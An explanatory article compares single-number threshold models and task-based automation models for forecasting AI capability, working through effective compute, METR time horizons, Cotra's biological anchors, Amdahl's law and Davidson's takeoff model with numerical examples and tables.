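# Single-number and task-based representations of AI capability in forecasting models

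## One set of inputs, three kinds of model

Forecasting models of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will be able to do some large body of work, or how fast their effects on the economy and on research will grow before then. Most of them start from the same two inputs, the computing power that developers use to train AI systems and the pace at which developers improve the algorithms. They produce a date, such as the year in which AI can do all of AI research, or a path, such as economic output year by year. To get from the inputs to the forecast, the modeller needs a rule that turns more computing power into more ability, and this rule is the model's representation of capability.

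Forecasting models represent AI capability in two main ways. A single-number model describes it by one quantity and forecasts that quantity's growth. A task-based model divides work into many tasks, each done by people or machines, and tracks how many have shifted to machines. Many models combine the two. In *GATE* (2025), an economic simulation by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which combine into one number. That number determines the share of tasks AI can do, which affects economic output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI.

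### Effective compute and thresholds

Developers can make an AI system more capable by training it with more computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or by finding algorithms that get more out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. If one FLOP with 2025 software achieves what ten FLOP achieved with 2020 software, a 2025 training run counts as ten times its actual FLOP. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, breaks effective compute into software quality, FLOP per dollar, and the dollars a developer spends on the largest training run.

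If compute grows 2.6-fold in a year and software becomes five times as efficient, the two multiply to give 13-fold growth. Those are the starting rates in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses", and other forecasters have used much slower growth.

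A single scale cannot represent an idea that gives a system an ability no amount of training with older methods could have produced. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI even with 2020 algorithms, and that all later research only reduces that amount. Epoch AI make the same simplification and list it among GATE's limitations, along with the omission of data as an input.

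A threshold model is a single-number model that predicts when its quantity will reach the level its builder thinks sufficient for a milestone. The forecaster estimates the quantity's current value, its growth rate and the level required, then calculates the date it reaches that level. Common choices for the quantity include effective compute and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

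### Tasks, schedules and bottlenecks

A task in these models is a piece of work small enough that either a person or a machine can do all of it, such as checking a change to a program or choosing the next experiment. The automated fraction, f, is the share of tasks that AI can do. Modellers differ on what "can do" means. Davidson counts a task only if AI could "readily" do it, meaning that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. He also weights each cognitive task by its economic value in 2020, so an f of 20% means tasks that make up a fifth of the total value, not a fifth of all tasks.

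Nobody observes f directly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that there is no complete list of AI research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI has taken over. The nearest attempt he finds comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers sorted its model development into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it, but published only the totals.

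The modeller therefore has to assume an automation schedule, the curve that gives the automated fraction at each level of effective compute. Davidson sets the effective compute needed for 20% and 100% automation and interpolates between them. Kwa uses an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Tadepalli derives his curve from the time horizon. He assumes that the lengths of research tasks follow a long-tailed distribution, so that each doubling of the horizon automates the same proportion of the work people still do, which he estimates at about 60%. If people did 80% of the work in a field, their share would fall to 32% after one doubling and 13% after two.

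A schedule need not be even. AI may be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, which people in the field often call jaggedness. In that case f can rise quickly through the work that suits AI and then slowly through the rest.

Amdahl's law is the simplest way to get from f to output. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and machines take over 60 of them, finishing their part instantly. Forty hours remain, so the job goes 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a fraction f of the work becomes instantaneous, the whole job speeds up by at most 1/(1−f). That is a factor of 2 at 50%, 5 at 80%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so most of the gain comes as f nears 100%. If the staff spend the hours they save on the remaining tasks, the same formula gives the rise in their output.

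The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against machines that join many processors in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in production runs were for data housekeeping, which computers had to do in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve this share but could hardly cut it to a third of its size, and concluded that housekeeping alone would limit throughput to between five and seven times the sequential rate. The paper contains no equations, but the formula gives nearly the same range: a sequential share of 20% sets a limit of five, and a share of 13% a limit of about seven and a half.

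The same logic can apply to an organisation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude now writes most of the code that its engineers merge, and that human review of the code has become a new bottleneck. A bottleneck task, or weak link, is one that AI cannot yet do and that limits total output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a stricter definition from the economist Pascual Restrepo, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the quantity of that task or the extra output from one more unit of it also grows without limit. The paper's candidates are physical tasks.

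How much a bottleneck limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Amdahl's law is the extreme case, σ = 0, in which nothing makes up for a missing task. The growth models that Tadepalli surveys mostly set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which makes the limit much weaker.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or a laboratory's work. Under Amdahl's law, uplift can be worked out from f and vice versa. Kwa's METR note puts f for AI research at 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026, which implies an uplift of between 1.33 and 2. A later note, Kwa (2026), calculates that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can substitute for that work, speeding up coding can at most double their output.

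Takeoff is the period from substantial partial automation to full automation and beyond. Davidson measures it as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary.

### The same progress under three representations

An example with round numbers shows how the representation affects a forecast. Suppose that AI can do 20% of the tasks in some field today, and that effective compute grows 13-fold every year, as it does at Kwa's starting rates. Suppose also that AI able to do all the tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as today's AI, which is Davidson's best guess for the gap between 20% and 100%. Davidson's figure is for cognitive work across the economy and Kwa's rates come from a model of AI research, so the combination is an illustration and not anyone's forecast.

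Several simplifying assumptions apply throughout. AI does not speed up its own development, and organisations deploy each new AI ability as soon as it exists. Automated tasks take no time, and workers move immediately to the tasks that remain. All tasks carry equal weight and none can substitute for another, so output relative to a world without AI is 1/(1−f), where f is the share of tasks automated.

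**Threshold.** The milestone requires 10,000 times today's effective compute. Solving 13^t = 10,000 gives t = 3.6 years, and that date is the model's only forecast. Effective compute reaches 13 times today's level after one year and 169 times after two, but the model has no rule for converting these figures into work done. It therefore can't distinguish a world where output has tripled after two years from one where nothing has changed.

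**Ordered tasks.** In this model, AI takes over the tasks one after another, from easiest to hardest, and f rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Each tenfold increase in effective compute takes 0.9 years and adds 20 percentage points to f. Full automation still comes at 3.6 years, because it requires the same effective compute of 10,000, but this model also describes the period before then. Halfway, after 1.8 years, f is 60% and output is 2.5 times the human-only level. Output reaches five times that level after 2.7 years and ten times after 3.1. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This acceleration comes entirely from the shrinking share of work left to humans, since the example excludes any feedback from AI to AI research.

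**Uneven profile.** Suppose that AI can learn 90% of the tasks on the 3.6-year path, but the last 10% are much harder and need another 10,000-fold increase. The automated fraction rises from 20% to 90% over the first 10,000-fold increase and from 90% to 100% over the second, each time linearly with the logarithm. Output reaches ten times on the milestone date from the threshold model, then grows more slowly. It reaches 20 times at 5.4 years, and full automation comes at 7.2 years.

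| Years from now | Effective compute (today = 1) | Threshold model | Ordered tasks: f and output | Uneven profile: f and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not reached | 20%, 1.25× | 20%, 1.25× |
| 0.9 | 10 | not reached | 40%, 1.7× | 37.5%, 1.6× |
| 1.8 | 100 | not reached | 60%, 2.5× | 55%, 2.2× |
| 2.7 | 1,000 | not reached | 80%, 5× | 72.5%, 3.6× |
| 3.6 | 10,000 | milestone | 100%, no limit | 90%, 10× |
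| 5.4 | 1 million | | | 95%, 20× |
| 7.2 | 100 million | | | 100%, no limit |

The hardest tenth of the work has little effect at first. Output doubles after 1.3 years with ordered tasks and after 1.5 years with the uneven profile, a difference of about two months. The difference grows to about five months for a tenfold rise in output and to 3.6 years for full automation. The date of full automation can therefore be quite different from the date of a large impact, and a forecaster who is badly wrong about the hardest tasks may still be nearly right about when the impact becomes large.

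In the uneven world, a threshold model can match either date, but not both. With the threshold at 10,000, it gets the date of tenfold output right but wrongly forecasts that no human work is left by then. With the threshold at 100 million, it gets the date of full automation right but does not forecast the tenfold rise 3.6 years earlier. Widening the error bars does not help much. Davidson thinks his gap could plausibly be anywhere from about one to about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or 0.9 to 7.2 years at 13-fold growth. The top of that range matches the date of full automation in the uneven world, but the threshold model still forecasts only that one event, while in the uneven world machines have taken over nine-tenths of the work by the halfway point.

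### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The most artificial assumption is probably the absence of feedback. When AI does part of the research that improves AI, effective compute grows faster as f rises. In Davidson's full model, with his best-guess inputs, the gap takes about 12 years to cross on human investment alone and about five once partial automation speeds up research and raises spending. (Both are longer than 3.6 years because he has effective compute growing about threefold a year before automation helps, against 13-fold here.) With feedback, the task schedule describes the years before full automation and also affects when it arrives, since early gains in research output bring that date forward. A threshold model that only extends a trend has no partial automation, so it cannot include these gains. Hard tasks also weaken the feedback loop, and *What if automating AI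 R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper for policymakers, lists them among the frictions that could hold it back.

Growth may also slow for reasons unrelated to automation. In Kwa's note, compute grows 2.6-fold a year only until 2029, then twofold in 2030 and less each year after that. Even if compute kept doubling every year and software kept improving fivefold a year, the second factor of 10,000 in the uneven world would take 4.0 years instead of 3.6.

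Assuming instant deployment affects the output figures but not the dates on which AI becomes able to do the work. Davidson says that his framework ignores lags between developing and deploying AI. If organisations needed a year to adapt to each new ability, every output figure in the table would be reached a year later, but the threshold model's 3.6 years would still be correct as the time until AI is capable.

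The assumption that automated tasks take no time matters most when f is close to 1. If machines do their share of the work s times as fast as people, the speedup is 1/((1−f) + f/s). For s = 10, that gives 2.2 instead of 2.5 at f = 60%, and 5.3 instead of 10 at f = 90%. At full automation the speedup is 10, where the table has "no limit". Tadepalli reaches a similar ceiling by counting the AI workers that a fixed stock of compute can run. In his model, research capacity never exceeds the human researchers plus the researcher-equivalents that this compute supplies, however many tasks AI can do.

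The contrast between the two questions depends on the assumption that people move to the remaining tasks. GATE lets users choose between two extremes, in which workers either shift smoothly to the tasks that machines cannot do or leave the labour force for good. In the example, where no task can stand in for another, people who leave add nothing to the tasks that hold output back. In that case, output in the uneven world would stay at the human-only level for the whole 7.2 years and jump only when the last task was automated, so large impact and full automation would arrive on the same day.

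## Capability as one number that crosses a threshold

If a quantity is now H₀ and doubles every d months, it will reach the threshold H₁ in d × log₂(H₁/H₀) months. Threshold forecasts use this formula to set the date, and the 3.6 years in the example above comes from this kind of calculation.

### The case for a single quantity

Forecasters who represent AI capability as one number accept that it leaves a lot out. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, best known for its AI 2027 scenario, concedes that benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) are only a proxy for real-world ability and that their trends sometimes break. The group extrapolates a benchmark anyway because its best guess is that forecasters who extend measured trends have historically done better than those who rely on intuition alone.

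A task-based model needs more information than anyone has. It requires a list of tasks, a weight for each and the order in which AI will master them, and Tadepalli could find no complete list even for AI research. These inputs also add assumptions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, considers a method less reliable when it needs many assumptions, and in *Forecasting transformative AI* he applies that standard to a threshold model that his own foundation produced. With a single measured quantity, researchers can test a 2019 system and this year's system in much the same way, draw a line through the results and find out within months whether the next system falls on it.

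Exponential growth also makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the threshold. If the quantity doubles every four months, a forecaster who sets the required level 100 times too low predicts the date 6.6 doublings, or 2.2 years, too early. That error is tolerable for someone who can't say exactly what human-level AI requires. An error in the growth rate matters more because it scales the entire predicted wait.

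The quantity need not measure ability. The AI Futures Project also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which it estimated at about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The group gives this result some weight but finds it partly silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. It also doesn't know what revenue would correspond to AI that can do almost everything (artificial general intelligence, or AGI).

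### From the speed of the brain to the cost of training one

The oldest threshold models of AI used the human brain to set the threshold. Roboticist Hans Moravec, inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked when computers would perform as many operations per second as a brain. By the AI Futures Project's account, Moravec forecast in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In 1999, he moved his date to 2040. That same year, Kurzweil predicted 2029, and he has kept to that date. Since 2001, Legg has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

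A computer as fast as a brain still has to learn what a person knows, so in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train a system to do the hardest things people do. The milestone in her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

In Karnofsky's summary, Cotra first set the size of the system at ten times that of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than biological ones. She then asked how much computation each attempt at a task takes, because a system learns by making a huge number of attempts. Labelling a photograph takes about a second of thought, while writing a scientific paper might take months. Technical reviewers disputed this part most. Some long tasks break down into short ones, as when a system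 learns to write the next sentence of an essay and then repeats the step. If the important tasks are like that, training takes far less computation.

Training a system of that size on tasks that take days to months would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021, more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra then projected that hardware would get cheaper, algorithms would improve, and developers would be willing to spend more, eventually $1 trillion or more on one system. She counted algorithmic gains as the equivalent amount of extra training compute, which makes this an effective-compute model. The forecast date is the year in which developers can afford the required compute.

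In round numbers, the cost has to fall a million-fold, from a million trillion dollars to one trillion, which takes 20 halvings. At one halving every 18 months, that is 30 years, ending in about 2051. At one halving a year, it ends in 2041. If the estimated requirement is ten times too high, the 18-month schedule is five years shorter.

Cotra's calculation used a probability range for each input and several alternative anchors. The most conservative anchor assumes that developers must repeat all the computation that animals performed during evolution. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them fall well short of the real requirement. The AI Futures Project gives her median as 2050. Karnofsky's summary gives more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

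The report is now mainly of historical interest, because its inputs are out of date. Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's, gave AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, according to the AI Futures Project, and the same model with updated figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Cotra had already revised her own view by then. AI Prophecy Index's *Thinker Profile*, a page on a site that collects AI predictions, puts her 2022 median at about 2040. She now works at METR, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" suggests she may not accept that reading of the evidence, which gives a date of 2027 at the latest, 23 years before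 her original median.

### The record of forecasts based on compute

The AI Futures Project says that this method has "a surprisingly good track record", and singles out Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg. It compares their predictions with what their contemporaries "probably would have said", but does not list any forecasts those contemporaries made at the time.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Position in November 2026 |
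|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Human level by 2010 on supercomputers, 2030 on personal computers | First date missed, second still open |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human level by 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human level by 2029 | Open |
| Legg | 2001 | 50% chance of human level by 2028 | Open |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI, median 2050 | Open |
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI in 2040 | Open, inputs ahead of his forecast |

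Only one of these dates has passed, and it was wrong. The others look good only to someone who already expects AGI in about 2030, as the AI Futures Project did when it made the claim, so the test is partly circular. The forecasts also can't all be right. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Kurzweil and Legg did better with a crude count of the brain's operations than Cotra and Davidson did with far more careful models, while Moravec's first date was 20 years too early and his corrected date 10 years too late. If it arrives around 2050, Cotra and Davidson did better.

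The claim still has some merit. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project also reports, gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Kurzweil and Legg had forecast much earlier dates more than twenty years before the survey. Progress since then has made their dates look less outlandish and the survey's second date look very late. This supports paying attention to compute trends, but does little to show whether anyone can use them to predict a date to within ten years.

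### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra had to start from the brain because the AI systems of 2020 could do so little of the work she cared about. By 2025 the AI Futures Project thought benchmark results gave better evidence about the requirement. It chose METR's time horizon as its benchmark. Like Cotra's disputed second step, the time horizon measures difficulty by length, but it does so by timing people.

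*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's researchers combined two existing sets of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 shorter new ones. All the tasks involved software engineering or research, and they ranged in length from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR paid people with relevant expertise to attempt them, with bonuses for speed or success and a limit of eight hours. According to emptysqua.re's review of the paper, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it, an average that gives less weight to a few very slow attempts.

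Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success, p, for a task that takes people h hours:

p = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^β)

H is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when h equals H, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes 80%. These lengths are in human hours. The measure does not account for how long the model runs, so a model with a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 12 hours.

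OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. That is ten and a half doublings in six years, or about one every seven months, the rate METR reported. Doubling has been faster recently. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged task suite, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

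These later figures rest on weaker measurements, because METR's suite had begun to run short of tasks hard enough for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks driving the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Estimating a model's horizon requires both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers 15 months of progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The choice of statistical method also started to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions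 on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting an error in the fitting procedure lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

METR raised the upper limit of its task suite on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months.

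Timing people on longer tasks costs more, however, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR also found much weaker results on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A good score on the main scale therefore doesn't guarantee good results on this kind of work, and METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend.

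### From 16 hours to a working year

Plain extrapolation assumes that the horizon keeps growing at its current rate until it reaches the length the milestone requires. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as 16 hours, the top of METR's original range, so reaching it from there takes about seven doublings. Reaching three working years takes about 1.6 more. The table also gives results for a 40-hour start, the working week reported in November.

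| Start and target | Doublings | 89 days each | 3.6 months each | 4 months each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours to one working year | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 16 hours to three working years | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 40 hours to one working year | 5.6 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 40 hours to three working years | 7.2 | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 2.4 years | 3.9 years |

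With METR's newest figures, a starting horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, AI reaches a horizon of one working year around the middle of 2028. If growth returns to its average rate since 2019, AI gets there in late 2029. The growth rate affects the date more than whether the threshold is one working year or three.

Nobody has good grounds for choosing either target, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for full automation of coding or whether a 100-year horizon is needed. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, a gap of 10.2 doublings, or 3.4 years at four months per doubling.

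In March 2025, the best-known time horizon was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, and the headline trend was a doubling every seven months. That trend would have given about six hours by November 2026. A doubling every four months, which METR mentioned at the time as a possible recent rate, would have given about 27 hours. The measured value was about 40 hours, although on a different suite with mostly estimated human times. The seven-month trend correctly predicted growth but underestimated the measured value by a factor of between six and seven, whereas sceptics had expected it to overestimate.

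Some of the people who use the trend also expected slower growth than has occurred. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a large share of developers' compute and could no longer grow so fast. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, for the same reason. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, benchmark trends have instead accelerated, in a way that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance.

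### Does the line have to be straight?

The plain version assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project thinks this can't hold forever. Suppose a horizon of X means that people should hire a human for software tasks much longer than X and use the AI for shorter ones. If AI will one day beat people at software tasks of any length, its horizon must become infinite, which can't happen through steady doubling. The group therefore prefers a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last.

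If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon goes from 16 hours to a working year in 1.7 years, compared with 2.3 years if every doubling takes four months. It reaches 100 working years after 2.5 years instead of 4.5 and becomes infinite after 3.3 years, so the choice of threshold hardly matters on such a curve. Kokotajlo reports that replacing his superexponential curve with an exponential one, with his other settings unchanged, delayed his forecast date for the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential version gave 2030.

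The data cannot easily settle which shape is right, and the scale itself is open to a more basic objection. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark results may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. This is only partly a problem for a threshold model, which only has to identify when AI passes a certain point. But to project that date, the forecaster has to assume that the trend is straight on some particular scale, and if capability has no natural unit, hours of human work may not be that scale. The best defence of using hours is that the horizon grew fairly steadily for six years, although it then grew faster.

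Other critics question how well the scale reflects real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary jobs: a program can score all of the tasks, none requires working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Kokotajlo adds that people who attempted the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who attempted the shorter ones, though he doubts that this changes the results much.

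Ramez Naam, an author and investor, estimates the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that, at 80% success, models handle internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. His estimates on METR's scale, which he derives from a general index of AI capability, are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

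If that ratio stayed fixed, it would delay every date in the table by a little over five doublings, or 1.7 to 1.8 years at four months each. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, which would be worse for the method because real-world horizons would then be doubling more slowly than the benchmark's. But staff choose which jobs to give to AI, and if they hand over harder ones as the models improve, the success rates in his data will rise more slowly than ability does. Even so, a forecast about AI research should give internal company tasks a lot of weight, and on this evidence the horizons on those tasks are much shorter than METR's.

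### Progress before the threshold

The design also leaves out the effects AI has before it reaches the threshold. Karnofsky listed this among the reasons why Cotra's dates might be too late. AI that falls short of transformative could still earn enough money to pay for larger training runs, or help researchers make compute cheaper, and either would help AI reach the threshold sooner. Other omissions could make the dates too early. The AI Futures Project points out that chip production, investment, recruitment and energy could all slow the growth of inputs, and extrapolating from past results assumes that none of them will.

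On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI already speeds up its own development, based on 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent inside Anthropic. They concluded that, on work that is easy to measure, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports the researchers' best guess that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. They ruled out extra computing power as the explanation.

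Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to Mother Jones. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Unlike them, METR saw the internal data, but its case for the 80% figure rests largely on evidence that no one else has seen.

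In a threshold model, the cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. A fitted trend already includes the effect of whatever help AI has given so far, and extrapolating it assumes that help stays constant. If reinforcement learning produced most of the recent steepening, the trend should flatten as developers run out of room to scale it up. If AI's own research work produced it, the trend should steepen further, because each new model does more of the work on the next one. Both explanations fit the few available data points, but they lead to different dates for crossing the threshold.

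Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. This uplift would measure one part of the feedback directly, and a forecaster could project when AI will make every engineer ten times as productive. But nobody has run good uplift studies regularly enough to produce a trend, so he extrapolates the time horizon instead.

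## One number that automates the economy's tasks in order

A forecaster can add the years of partial automation to a threshold model, while keeping its single quantity, by using an automation schedule that orders the economy's tasks from easiest to hardest for AI, as in the ordered-tasks example above. Davidson illustrates this with Moravec's image of a landscape of skills, such as arithmetic, chess and science, that AI gradually covers like a rising tide.

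Two large models use this design. Davidson built his in 2023 to estimate how long takeoff would last. Epoch AI built GATE in 2025 to trace how automation would affect output, investment and growth.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson starts with the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His median, based on Cotra's estimates, is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This means experts in 2020 could have trained such a system if they had been given that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it.

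He then asks how much less compute AI would need to do only 20% of cognitive tasks by value. He calls the ratio between the two requirements the effective FLOP gap, and his best guess is the 10,000 used in the example above. He could not measure the gap directly because, judging by AI companies' revenue, the systems of 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of tasks, so he relied on rough comparisons.

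Some of these suggest a wide gap. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed from the difference in their abilities that crossing the gap might take two jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude more compute. Benchmark trends suggested that language models would solve some tests with 10,000 times less compute than others, and the tasks in an economy vary more than language tests do. The hardest work may also need a kind of training that uses more compute. If AI can learn the easiest fifth of tasks from ten-second attempts but needs month-long attempts to learn the rest, the difference in length alone adds about five orders of magnitude to the gap.

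Other comparisons suggest a narrow gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", as Davidson puts it, a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points, which he thinks is enough to cross the gap. Training a neural network ten times as large might take 100 times the compute, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude. Practical obstacles to automating part of a job also narrow the gap. If firms have to reorganise a whole job before AI can take over a fifth of it, then by the time they can readily use AI for that fifth, it may be nearly good enough for the rest.

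Davidson also set an upper limit on the gap. Scaling up the best systems of 2023 by a factor of 300 would have brought them to about 10^27 effective FLOP, which he thought was too little to automate 20% of tasks. The gap could therefore be at most nine orders of magnitude, and he settled on four.

The low estimate, which is based on brain size, treats ability as a single scale, and Davidson notes that it ignores how much better AI may be at some tasks than at others. The higher estimates mostly come from observing AI systems whose abilities are uneven. The gap is therefore a single parameter that is largely a guess about how uneven AI's abilities will be.

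### How fast AI crosses the gap

The length of takeoff depends on how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run. Davidson assumes that investment continues on its existing trend until AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, when investors and governments "wake up" to its value. After that, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips triples each year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles about every three years. Spending grows by 17% a year on hardware research and 25% a year on software research.

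He converts research spending into progress with semi-endogenous growth models, in which steady progress takes ever more effort because research gets harder as a field advances. In the data he fits, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software research, each doubling produced roughly 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

In a simple version of this calculation, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.4 once the share of chips reaches its cap, so closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. The full model includes more bottlenecks, so human investment alone takes 12 years to close the gap, and feedback from AI cuts that to five.

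The size of this feedback depends on σ. If AI only matches people's output on the tasks it takes over, Amdahl's law gives the rise in output. But developers can run many more AIs than there were workers, and if σ is above zero, the extra output on automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage elsewhere. With unlimited AI on the automated tasks, output rises by

1 / (1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 the exponent is 1 and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. Davidson's best guess is equivalent to σ = 0.67, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64, depending on how many AIs are running.

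Davidson uses the same formula for research and for the whole economy, but he reserves some tasks for equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, the compute used for experiments plays this role. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI, with no extra equipment, would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. Developers in the model can also make up for a smaller training run by having the AI think longer, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. This alone brings full automation forward by about five years.

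The five-year takeoff assumes Davidson's best guess for every input. He also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he found plausible, and the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years. The median is shorter partly because, when the requirement for full automation is low, the gap between it and the requirement for 20% can't be wide. Davidson also redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. These two effects reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Another reason is that AI research is easier to automate than other work in some runs, so AI may do 40% of research tasks, for example, when it can do 20% of the economy's.

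One in ten of the model's runs took less than ten months, and one in ten took more than 12 years. Davidson's own forecast also has a median of three years, but with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He widened the range to allow for sudden advances and for delays that the model leaves out.

These runs also describe how the economy changes before full automation:

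| Years before full automation | World output doubles every | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% |

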